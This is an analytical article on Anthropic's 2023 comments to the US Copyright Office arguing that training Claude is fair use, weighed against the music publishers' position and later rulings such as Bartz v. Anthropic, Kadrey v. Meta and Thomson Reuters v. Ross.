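# Anthropic's 2023 Copyright Office comments on AI training and fair use

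## The Copyright Office inquiry, the lyrics suit and fair use

On 30 October 2023, Anthropic filed thirteen pages of comments with the US Copyright Office on how it thinks copyright law applies to its Claude models (Anthropic, 2023). Large language models like Claude learn to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, much of it under copyright, and can then write text of their own. Janel Thamkul, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, submitted the comments in response to a public inquiry the Office had opened two months earlier. The trade association of US music publishers filed comments in the same inquiry, dated the same day, and took the opposite view of training. By then, a group of music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics.

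Anthropic's central claim is that training Claude on copyrighted works is fair use, the defence in US law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The company says it copies text only as an intermediate step, to work out statistical relationships between words, and that the copies never go to a reader. It therefore argues that developers need neither consent nor a licence, and adds that requiring licences for all training would make most works unavailable, because nobody actively manages the rights in them. It also argues that extra competition from new works is not the kind of market harm that defeats fair use. Anthropic says that if Claude produces an infringing passage, the user who prompted it will generally be responsible, but accepts that courts can hold a service liable for its users' infringement in some circumstances. It lists guardrails against such passages, including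 filters on Claude's outputs, and thinks existing legal tests can deal with any that get through.

The Office had told commenters that it did not expect everyone to answer every question, and Anthropic answered 22 of the 34 numbered questions. It skipped question 26, which concerns what happens to copyright management information, such as the names of a work's author and owner, when a model trained on the work produces text. The publishers' suit includes a claim about this issue. The omission may mean nothing, since Anthropic also skipped questions that a maker of text models has little reason to answer, such as one on sound recordings. But the comments also do not mention the suit or song lyrics.

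### Docket 2023-6

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. In April and May 2023 it held four public listening sessions on generative AI, with nearly 90 participants. On 30 August it published a notice of inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), under Docket 2023-6. The notice covers the use of copyrighted works in training, copyright in material that AI systems generate, liability when that material infringes, and the imitation of a person's identity or style.

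Three of the 34 questions cover most of the dispute between Anthropic and the music publishers. The Office asked in question 8 when unauthorised training would be fair use, and in a sub-question whether to measure market harm by competition with one work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. Question 9 was whether owners should have to agree before anyone trains on their works (opt in) or should have to object (opt out). Question 25 was who should be liable for an infringing output: the developer of the model, the developer of the product built on it, the user or somebody else.

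The Copyright Office first asked for comments by 18 October 2023 and replies by 15 November. In September the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) moved those dates to 30 October and 29 November, and in mid-November it extended the reply deadline again, to 6 December (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). The publishers sued Anthropic on 18 October, the original deadline for comments. Because of the extension, Anthropic was already a defendant in a copyright case when it filed its comments.

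IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025) reports 10,371 comments from lawyers, academics, companies and members of the public. OpenAI, Google and Meta also filed comments and shared Anthropic's reading of the law. So did Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free licences, which argued in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* that training is generally fair use. In the reply round, each side could answer the other. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023), for example, rebut what the association called "flawed and inaccurate assertions" by some technology companies and their investors.

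The inquiry could not settle whether Anthropic or anyone else had infringed a copyright. The Copyright Office was gathering facts and opinions for a study, as part of its statutory duty to conduct studies and advise Congress, and disputes between particular parties stayed with the courts. No one cross-examined the commenters. Both Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude and the music publishers' account of how training affects them were advocacy.

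The U.S. Copyright Office released its study in parts, listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Study*: digital replicas of people in July 2024, copyright in AI outputs in January 2025, and training on 9 May 2025, as a "pre-publication version". In the third part, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the Office offers a framework for analysing fair use and expressly declines to give an opinion on specific cases. A judge may find the framework persuasive but does not have to follow it.

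### The music publishers' association

The National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), founded in 1917, is the main trade association of US music publishers, the companies that own or manage the rights in songs. It also represents the songwriters who work with them. The NMPA says its members account for the substantial majority of the market for US copyrighted musical works.

Danielle Aguirre, Shannon Sorensen and Eric Sunray submitted NMPA's comments of 30 October 2023. They met thirteen of the Office's staff by video on 6 May 2024. Four days later Sorensen sent a letter, NMPA's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 6, 2024* (2024), recording what the three had said. "Ex parte" means one side met the Office without the others present. The letter deals mainly with social media platforms that license their users' posts to AI developers.

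NMPA says that its members are not "opposed to AI" and that it expects generative tools to be of real help to human songwriters. But it warns that generative AI may prove in hindsight to be "the greatest risk to the human creative class that has ever existed". It argues that protecting creators too little could do irreversible harm, while protecting them too much would only delay AI models somewhat, and it points out that prominent people in the AI industry had themselves called for a pause that spring. NMPA calls these risks "profoundly asymmetrical" and asks the Office to favour human creators wherever it is unsure.

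That is an argument for lawmakers, and a reasonable one to make to an office that advises Congress. It is less useful in court, where a judge has to apply fair use as it stands. Owners have a different, smaller advantage there, because fair use is a defence and the party that did the copying has to establish it.

NMPA told the Office that Congress did not yet need to amend the Copyright Act to deal with infringement by AI, because the existing framework should be robust and flexible enough. Anthropic was also content with existing law, and each was confident that the statute already favoured its own side. NMPA did, however, want new legislation on record-keeping, the disclosure of training data and the labelling of AI-generated material.

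### The lyrics suit

On 18 October 2023 the publishers filed *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in the federal court in Nashville, Tennessee. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Suit Says Anthropic AI Model Copies Song Lyrics* (2023) described it as apparently the music industry's first suit against a generative AI company. The publishers brought a second case in January 2026, over more than 20,000 works according to Fortune (2026), and the two cases are now called Concord I and Concord II.

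Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) names all eight plaintiffs, which are publishing companies from three businesses, Universal, Concord and ABKCO. NMPA, a trade association, is not a plaintiff. It shares the plaintiffs' view that training needs permission, but its comments are its own reading of the law, not a pleading in the case. Universal also sent the Office its own comments.

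The publishers allege that Anthropic copied their lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduces those lyrics, sometimes almost word for word, when users ask for them. Brittain (2023) reported in *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* that the complaint covered at least 500 songs, including the Beach Boys' "God Only Knows" and Beyoncé's "Halo". The number is now 499.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) describes the training claim as one of direct infringement, meaning that Anthropic itself made the unlawful copies. For lyrics that Claude produces when prompted by a user, the publishers also pleaded secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's infringement. They also alleged that Anthropic stripped copyright management information from the lyrics. The disputes over training and outputs were both unresolved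 in March 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers moved that month for partial summary judgment, a ruling before trial on questions for which no material fact is in dispute.

Anthropic, which is based in California, asked the court in Nashville to dismiss the suit or transfer it. On 24 June 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the publishers had not shown personal jurisdiction, meaning that Anthropic's ties to Tennessee were not enough for a court there to try the case. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case and sent it to the Northern District of California.

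The transfer from Tennessee to California changed which fair use precedents bind the court. Federal trial courts must follow the appeals court for their own region, which for California is the Ninth Circuit. Two of the precedents Anthropic relied on in its comments, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, are Ninth Circuit decisions that excused copying done as a step in making a new product. They would not have bound a judge in Tennessee, but a judge in California must follow them or explain why training a language model is different.

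### What copyright protects in a lyric

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. Record companies generally hold the one in the recording. Publishers deal in the one in the musical work, which, as NMPA explained to the Office, includes both the music and the words. A text file of the words to "Halo" is therefore a copy of something that belongs to a publisher, which is how a model that handles only text became the subject of a music lawsuit.

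Copyright in the words has limits, however. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act puts ideas, methods, principles and discoveries beyond the reach of any copyright owner. Copyright covers the expression of an idea and leaves the idea itself free. Take two lines from an imaginary song:

> The kettle's cold, your chair's pushed in,
> I set two cups out once again.

Anyone may write another song about a widower who still lays the table for two. Rhymed couplets and eight-syllable lines are also free to use, as is the fact that "cups" comes after "two" in the lyrics. The songwriter's copyright covers the particular wording and versions too close to it.

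Anthropic places what Claude learns on the unprotected side of that line, as facts about how words go together. Even if that is right, it does not defeat the training claim, because a developer who wants only the statistics has to copy the whole lyric to get them, and that copy contains the protected words. NMPA goes further and counts assembling a training dataset as infringement even if nobody trains a model on it. Section 102(b) leaves a developer free to use the facts in a lyric but does not cover the copying needed to extract them, so Anthropic needs fair use to defend that copying.

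Section 107 of the Act gives courts four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original, counts in favour of fair use.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
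4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Suppose a critic reviews the imaginary song and quotes the two lines to make fun of the kettle. The critic's purpose is criticism, which differs from the song's purpose. A lyric is creative work, which counts against the critic, but the critic took only two lines out of perhaps thirty, and nobody will read the review in place of the song. This is comfortably fair use despite the one factor against it. Now suppose a website prints all thirty lines beside its advertisements. This is very unlikely to be fair, because the site's visitors want the words for the same reason any listener does, the site has taken all of them, and it replaces a licensed lyrics site that would have paid the publisher.

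Training has something in common with each of them. The developer copies all thirty lines, as the website did, and does so for a commercial product, but nobody reads the copy and the developer did not make it to be read. Music Business Worldwide's *NMPA* summarises the publishers' position as a claim that training fails on every factor. Anthropic concentrates on the first and fourth, arguing that Claude serves a different purpose from the works it learned from and does not replace them in the market. It can do this because courts weigh the factors together, so a defendant can lose on the creative nature of the work and the amount copied and still win the case.

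## Whether copying works to train Claude is fair use

Anthropic's answer to Question 8, on when training is fair use, takes about two pages. Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Training copies text in order to analyse it statistically.
2. The copies are an intermediate step towards new text, and users never receive them.
3. The analysis extracts facts about how words and concepts relate across the whole body of text, and nobody can own those facts.
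4. The use is therefore non-expressive. It has nothing to do with the reasons people read the works, and that makes it transformative.

The first premise is largely undisputed. NMPA gave the Office a similar account of how some models break works into small pieces, called tokens, and learn where each is likely to appear. NMPA disputes the second premise because it thinks the finished model still contains a copy of what it trained on. Whether it does depends on how much the model memorizes.

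The third premise is true of some of what a model learns, such as which word follows which in the imaginary song about the widower. But a model that trains on that song and thousands like it may also get better at conveying grief through a detail such as a cold kettle, without mentioning grief. That is a songwriting technique, and the model would have learned it from the songwriter's choice of words. Nobody owns that technique either, so Anthropic may still be right that anyone is free to use it.

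Anthropic uses "non-expressive" to mean that nobody receives the author's expression. NMPA instead considers what developers want from a work, and says they "copy expression for expression's sake". Both descriptions could be true of the same copy, so a court has to decide which matters.

### Search engines and video games

Anthropic supports its argument with two groups of cases. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google had scanned complete books so that people could search them and see short snippets. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of universities had built a searchable library of more than ten million works. The appeals court in New York found the search functions transformative in both cases. In the Google case, it also approved a tool that charts how often a word appears in books from different periods. Of the uses in these cases, this tool comes closest to Anthropic's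 first premise because it relies on copying books in order to count words.

But a chart of word frequencies cannot stand in for a book, whereas a language model produces prose. This is NMPA's main objection to the comparison. Google sent readers to the original books, limited the snippets so they couldn't serve as a substitute, and created no new books. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, named Anthropic in its reply comments and made a similar argument about all the search cases, saying that the search engines pointed back to the original and generative AI does not.

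One case on Anthropic's list, *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), does not fit that description. The company kept copies of high school students' papers to check later papers for plagiarism, and it won even though it was not sending readers to the students' essays. The Copyright Alliance sets the case aside as unique, partly because there is no legitimate market for high school papers. That distinction is fair under the fourth factor, but it does not explain why the first factor favoured the company, and the case helps Anthropic on that factor. Anthropic still lacks a search or plagiarism case in which the defendant's product generated new text.

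The second group of cases concerns reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to find out what a game needed to run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company copied PlayStation software to build an emulator, a program for playing PlayStation games on a personal computer. Both defendants won in the Ninth Circuit, although their products competed with the plaintiffs'. Anthropic adds that the Supreme Court cited both decisions favourably in *Google v. Oracle* (2021).

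NMPA cites *Sega* too, to argue that intermediate copying still infringes. The two citations are consistent, because the Ninth Circuit held that intermediate copies fall within the owner's exclusive rights but excused Accolade's as fair use.

The Copyright Alliance lists four features of the reverse-engineering cases that it thinks AI training lacks:

- The works were computer programs, which get weaker protection than traditional literary works.
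- The defendants could not get a licence.
- They copied in order to make products work together.
- The copying prevented anti-competitive behaviour.

The first and third points are the most damaging to Anthropic. Accolade had to copy Sega's code because there was no other way to learn what the console required. An AI developer cannot teach a model the patterns of English without copying a great deal of English text, but it does not need any particular song. The second point is more open to argument. Anthropic says nobody manages the rights in most works, but music publishers do manage theirs.

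Anthropic also cites *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a dispute over public tax records stored in a copyrighted database, as a case that found intermediate copying fair. When OpenAI cited the same case, the Copyright Alliance replied that the defendant had not raised fair use and the court had not ruled on it. The court did say in passing that such copying would be allowed if there were no other way to reach the data, which gives Anthropic some support, though less than a holding would.

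### Two readings of Warhol

Five months before the comments, the Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made a screenprint from the photograph. Decades later, Warhol's foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court considered only the licensing, not the making of the print, and found that the licensing had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, to illustrate a magazine piece about Prince. The foundation lost on the first factor even though Warhol had added new expression.

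Anthropic discusses the case in one paragraph and reads it as support for its position. It argues that if a shared purpose counts against the copier, a different purpose should count in the copier's favour, and that the purpose of training is to learn how words relate. The logic is sound, but it assumes that a court should judge the purpose of training separately from the purpose of the model.

NMPA disagrees, saying that the purpose of training is to create works that compete with the ones copied, and that a copier needs a better justification than "I can make it better", a phrase it takes from the Court. Anthropic makes this objection easier to raise by telling the Office that Claude serves as "a creative companion" and that training extracts patterns "in order to create new outputs". Anthropic cannot easily use Claude's outputs to show that training is useful and then ask a court to disregard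 them.

NMPA is not consistent on this either. Its argument about purpose depends on what models produce, yet a footnote on market harm says that outputs should not factor into the analysis of copying for training. Its best evidence, a quotation from OpenAI about MuseNet, also concerns a different kind of product. MuseNet generated music meant to sound like a particular genre or artist. *Warhol* applies easily to a model that trains on music to make music. Claude occasionally writes songs, but it also summarises message threads, compares contracts and tutors students.

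The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* weakens the older cases. Anthropic had written that courts have recognised this sort of transformative use as lawful in the past. The Alliance replied that this may be true of the past, but that a defendant who wins on transformative use is now much less certain to win the case. It cites a study of decisions from 2006 to 2010 in which every defendant whose use was transformative won. It argues that, after *Warhol*, transformative purpose is only one part of the first fair use factor, and a commercial motive counts for more when the copying has little justification.

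The Alliance goes too far when it doubts whether older cases decided on transformative use are still good law. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court did not overrule *Sega*, *Connectix* or the Google Books decision, and the Copyright Office still treated all three as guidance in 2025. But *Warhol* makes it harder for Anthropic to end the analysis at the intermediate step.

### The Copyright Office's answer

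In the third part of its AI study, the Copyright Office partly agreed with each side. It concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". As an example, the Office said it is hard to compare copies of Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* in several languages with a model that can translate emails, correct grammar and answer questions about twentieth-century literature without seeing a transformation.

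The Office treats transformativeness as a matter of degree. A model deployed only for research, or for a closed task such as content moderation, is at the most transformative end. An image model trained further on a popular animated series to draw its characters is at the other end. Training on a specific type of work to make more work for the same audience falls in between. The Office calls this "at best, modestly transformative" and gives the example of an audio model that trains on recordings to generate new ones.

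That example is close to NMPA's position. The Office had quoted NMPA twice earlier in the report, once on musical works and once for the line about copying expression for its own sake. But it did not adopt NMPA's view that such training always fails the first factor. Claude does many of the things that the Office considers transformative, and it can also write lyrics on request.

The Office also quotes Anthropic, as its first example of a company that describes training as non-expressive, and a few pages later calls that argument "mistaken". It says language models absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it regards as "the essence of linguistic expression". One of its sources is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study in which Anthropic's own researchers found mechanisms inside a model that seem to plan rhymes in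 advance. Anthropic had cited its earlier research of this kind to show that models work with general concepts. The later study does not contradict that, but a mechanism for planning rhymes fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that it has no interest in the expressive side of a lyric.

The Office also rejects the comparison with human learning. Anthropic had told it that existing works have always been the building blocks from which people learn their craft. The Office answers that a student who wants to learn from all the books in a library still has to borrow or buy them, and that copying them all would not be fair use. It adds that people remember imperfectly what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed.

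More than a year after promising a final version of the report "in the near future", the Copyright Office had still published only a pre-publication version. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025), that version came out a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before it reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. Perlmutter challenged the dismissal. The law firm Lowenstein (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order allowing Perlmutter to stay in office, and suggests that formal publication could follow.

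### Bartz v. Anthropic and the pirate libraries

Six weeks after the Office released its report, a court applied fair use to Anthropic's own training. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, had sued the company in the Northern District of California over books. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on three kinds of copying:

| What Anthropic did | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Copied books to train its models | Fair use |
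| Bought printed books, scanned them and discarded the paper | Fair use |
| Downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library | Not fair use |

Judge Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". Anthropic had asked for this result in 2023, but the judge did not need Anthropic's third and fourth premises to reach it. The authors had argued that the models learned from their creative expression and not just from unprotectable facts. Judge Alsup answered that people also read great books for their expression, remember them and write something influenced by them, without infringing. The Copyright Office had just rejected this comparison between AI training and human reading. The judge also stressed that the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, a claim the music publishers do make about their lyrics.

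The ruling on the library is harder to square with the comments. In answer to Question 6, on what it trains with, Anthropic named four sources:

- publicly available information on the internet
- datasets obtained commercially from third parties
- data from users and from companies hired to label or create it
- data generated internally

Anthropic told the Copyright Office that its web crawler follows site operators' instructions and does not access password-protected pages, and that it conducts "legal and ethical diligence" on its data. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from a dataset called Books3 and two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. The downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, before Anthropic submitted its comments.

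Anthropic did not mention any of these collections in the comments. The phrase "publicly available information on the Internet" may literally cover them, since anybody could download them, but a reader at the Copyright Office would not have guessed that. When it settled the case, Anthropic said that it had not used the pirated books to build models it released to the public. If that is true, its list of sources for Claude could be accurate even without the library. But the Office had also asked, in sub-question 6.4, whether developers keep training materials after training, and why. Anthropic did not address this in its answer to Question 6, and the fact that it kept pirated books in a permanent library was central to the part of the case it lost.

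Whether the library counts as a separate use is disputed. Judge Alsup treated it as one, so a good purpose for training did not excuse the downloads. The Copyright Office had said that whether copying for a dataset is transformative depends on what the dataset is for, and that knowingly using pirated works should count against fair use but not decide the matter. Two days after Judge Alsup ruled, another judge in the same district took a view closer to the Office's in *Kadrey v. Meta* and considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served.

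Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Statutory damages start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 for deliberate infringement, so the settlement is about four times the minimum per book. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

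The parties settled before an appeals court had reviewed the training ruling. Other trial judges are free to disagree with it, and copyright owners are still trying to persuade them to. In an October 2026 brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that training is not transformative and that OpenAI should not rely on *Bartz*. It also repeated its case against the search and reverse-engineering precedents, and said that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use.

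### Songbooks and Concord II

After the *Bartz* findings, the music publishers tried to add a piracy claim to their existing suit, because pirate libraries of books also contain songbooks and sheet music. The judge, Eumi Lee, refused in October 2025. In January 2026 they filed Concord II instead, alleging that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download pirated songbooks and sheet music containing their works. BitTorrent users usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it, so the allegation covers distributing the works as well as copying them.

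This claim does not depend on whether training is fair use. Under Judge Alsup's approach, the publishers could lose the argument over training and still recover for the downloads. Under the approach in *Kadrey*, the downloads are harder to separate from the training.

On 4 November 2026 the court dismissed the complaint with leave to amend, so the publishers may file a revised version. Such a dismissal concerns what the publishers wrote in their complaint and does not establish where Anthropic got its songbooks or whether taking them was lawful.

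### Lyrics alone or language in general

In the 2026 motions on training in Concord I, the parties mainly dispute how a court should describe the purpose of the copying. The publishers say it must consider only the purpose of copying the lyrics. Anthropic says it used lyrics, along with the rest of the training data, to teach Claude language in general.

*Warhol* gives the publishers a good starting point because the Supreme Court told judges to examine the specific use of the specific work. Each lyric has its own copyright, and a songwriter's loss is no smaller because Anthropic also copied other kinds of text. If the use is training on lyrics so that Claude can write lyrics, it resembles the Copyright Office's example of the audio model. Anthropic can reply that it never trained a model on lyrics alone, and that Claude closely fits the Office's description of training on a large and diverse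 dataset, which the Office said will often be transformative.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. It had taken the same side in the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry. As the Copyright Alliance quotes it, the foundation told the Office that training involves making observations about patterns in a large body of works, and that copying for this has "a different purpose and message" from the works themselves. The Alliance objected that this analysis stops too early, before the model has produced anything.

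Anthropic's own answer creates a difficulty for it. If Claude learned only general English from lyrics, it could have learned the same thing from other text, and Anthropic has less reason to say that it needed the lyrics. If Claude learned something it could not have learned from other text, such as how to write a chorus, Anthropic had a reason to copy the lyrics, but the purpose of the copying is much closer to that of the songs. Evidence that Anthropic went looking for lyrics would help the publishers, while evidence that it collected them along with the rest of the web would help Anthropic.

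This difficulty does not defeat the argument, though. Training Claude did not require any particular novel either, and Judge Alsup still thought copying whole books was reasonable, because training requires so much text that a test of strict necessity would rule out every work if each were considered separately.

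## Harm to the market, consent and licensing

Training on the imaginary song about the widower could cost its publisher money in three ways. Claude might print the lyric for someone who would otherwise have visited a licensed lyrics site. It might write another song about a widower that competes with the original for listeners. The publisher might also miss out on a fee it could have charged Anthropic for permission to train on the song, if Anthropic had asked. The two sides disagree about which of these losses count under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work.

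In 2023, Anthropic told the Copyright Office that training Claude does not prevent the sale of the original works. It said the key question is whether a use substitutes for the original, "not simply whether the use creates a more competitive marketplace". It cited Senate testimony by Matthew Sag, a law professor, for this point rather than a court ruling.

Anthropic accepted that models like Claude might cause short-term economic disruption, but called this "unlikely to be a copyright issue." It said policymakers should take the disruption seriously outside copyright law and weigh it against the long-term benefits to workers and the economy. On this view, a songwriter who loses work to Claude would probably have no copyright claim, though they may deserve help from Congress.

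### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Anthropic supported its point about disruption by citing a ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that was then five weeks old. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a rival search engine. Its contractors used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 memos, which Ross used to train its software to recognize good answers. In the 2023 ruling, Judge Stephanos Bibas left fair use to a jury. In February 2025, he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

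On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed that decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had set out to compete directly with Westlaw, run advertisements comparing the two, and won over some law firms.

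Ross's search engine returned passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and wrote no text of its own. Ross still lost, so a developer can fail on fair use even if its customers never receive the text it copied. This is a problem for Anthropic, whose argument relies heavily on Claude's outputs being new. But Anthropic can distinguish the case, because Ross copied one company's work to build a substitute for that company's product, and Claude is not a substitute for a music publisher. The ruling also does not bind the court in California. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

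### Market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-made works harm the market for the originals even when no output copies any of them. The Copyright Office endorsed this theory in the third part of its AI study. It noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market, and said that the speed and scale of AI generation "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of work a model trained on. The Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer human-written ones.

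The two California judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated works counts as market harm. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and thought copyright law was not concerned with either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. He predicted that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor".

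Meta still won the case, which thirteen authors had brought over its use of their books to train its Llama models. They argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of licence fees and that Llama could reproduce their text, but Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the court found neither argument persuasive. They had no meaningful evidence of dilution, according to White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI is Fair Use*. Because Meta won, Judge Chhabria's support for the dilution theory did not decide the case, and other judges can adopt or ignore it.

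The problem with dilution is that songwriters have never had a right to be free of rivals. Anyone may listen to the widower song and then write a hundred others on the same theme. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued similarly in a brief supporting Anthropic that copyright exists to promote progress, not to protect incumbents. RIAA, joined by NMPA and six other organisations, gave the music industry's answer in *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). They argue that Anthropic, unlike an ordinary rival, copied every lyric in full, and that fair use has to account for any substitution that results from the copying.

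I think the harder question is causation. Claude would write much the same songs about widowers if Anthropic had left this one song out of the training data, so it is hard to blame the dilution on copying that song. The publishers can reply that the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. The comparison would then be with a model trained on no unlicensed lyrics, which might well write worse songs, but nobody can tell how much worse without evidence. Anthropic's claim that it had no particular need for lyrics hurts it on the first factor but may help it here, because if the claim is true, copying the lyrics probably did little to make Claude a better competitor.

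### Why a lost licence fee is circular

Suppose a publisher would have charged Anthropic a dollar to train on a song. Anthropic owed that dollar only if training is not fair use, so a court that counts the lost dollar as harm when deciding whether training is fair has assumed the answer. It would also find harm in nearly every case, since even a critic who quotes two lines could have offered to pay for them. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) reports that Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as market harm for this reason.

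Courts count some lost licensing fees as market harm. In its 2023 comments, NMPA quoted *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the appeals court in New York limited these to fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". The music organisations argue that a market for training licences already exists, so counting lost fees is no longer circular. The Copyright Office partly agreed. It said that a licensing market need not be long-standing or exhaustive, and that unlicensed training should count against fair use where licences are available. It also said that there is no market to harm where developers cannot get licences.

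A working licensing market makes the loss of licence fees less speculative, but it does not prove that the law requires a licence. Anthropic, which considers training fair use, told the Office that developers may still pay for special access to a dataset. They may also pay to avoid a lawsuit.

### Whether developers should have to ask

In its answers to Questions 9, 10 and 13, on consent and licensing, Anthropic gives practical reasons not to require licences for all training. It says that nobody manages the rights in most works, such as comments on websites, and that pages scraped from the web usually lack ownership information. It expects a general licensing rule to make models less useful and more prone to bias.

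NMPA replies that US copyright is an opt-in system and that the music industry already licenses in bulk. YouTube, TikTok, Peloton and others have obtained licences covering the vast majority of the market, often through model agreements, and NMPA sees "absolutely no reason why AI developers cannot do the same". It also lists three early training deals: OpenAI's with the Associated Press, Meta's with Shutterstock, and Stability AI's with the music library AudioSparx.

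These examples show that a developer can license songs and news stories, but not how it could license a forum comment from 2009. However, Anthropic objects only to a rule that *always* requires licences, and it gives no reason why a developer could not license works whose owners are easy to find, such as song lyrics.

Anthropic also doubts that anyone could set a sensible price. If a developer divided $100 million equally among a billion documents, each owner would get ten cents, and raising that to $10 would cost $10 billion. Anthropic argues that a royalty large enough to matter to individual creators could make the model uneconomical to build. NMPA would leave prices to negotiation. It opposes compulsory licensing, in which the government decides the terms, because songwriters are already subject to one such scheme and can't choose whom they deal with under it. Anthropic also sees serious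 practical problems with collective licensing, so neither side is asking for a government scheme.

Anthropic also argues that only the richest companies could afford to comply. It says this would particularly harm research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), because large models behave differently from small ones and fewer groups could afford to build them. NMPA's evidence partly supports the claim about the richest companies, since the AI developers it names as experienced music licensees are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. NMPA also suggests that some models can do well on small, carefully chosen datasets, and cites Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. Koala is a weak example, because its makers started with a Meta model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

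The argument about cost is less persuasive from Anthropic today than it was in 2023. The music organisations cite Anthropic's February 2026 announcement that it had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. An exception for academic research could protect safety work without excusing a company of that size. But NMPA is suspicious of such exceptions and points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory.

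Anthropic made two concessions. It supported efforts to let owners signal their preferences in "consistent, practical and granular ways", as long as this did not interfere with the quality, reproducibility or evaluation of models. It also said that, as a public benefit corporation, it was open to discussing "appropriate permission regimes". It did not commit to either the signals or the regimes.

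Preference signals are of little use to music publishers. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away, but publishers do not run most of the sites where their lyrics appear, such as streaming services, lyrics sites and social media, and do not know where all the pirated copies are. NMPA therefore rejects any opt-out system. It adds that requiring copyright owners to opt out might breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids making copyright depend on formalities.

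### When a platform sells its users' posts

In its May 2024 letter, NMPA raised a problem with licences themselves. Reddit had agreed to let Google train on its users' posts, in a deal reportedly worth more than $203 million over several years. Reddit's terms give it the right to sublicense whatever users upload. But a fan who posts the whole widower song has no rights in it to grant, and Google's payment goes to Reddit rather than the publisher.

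Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects platforms from liability for what their users upload if they meet conditions such as removing infringing material when the copyright owner complains. NMPA argued that this protection cannot cover a platform that sells the material to others, and asked the Office to say that such sales put the protection at risk. It also noted that a takedown removes a lyric from the website but not from a dataset that someone has already copied, or from a model that has trained on it.

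The letter complicates NMPA's case for licensing. The Reddit deal shows that AI companies will pay for training data, but a developer can pay a lot and still lack the consent of the people who own the works.

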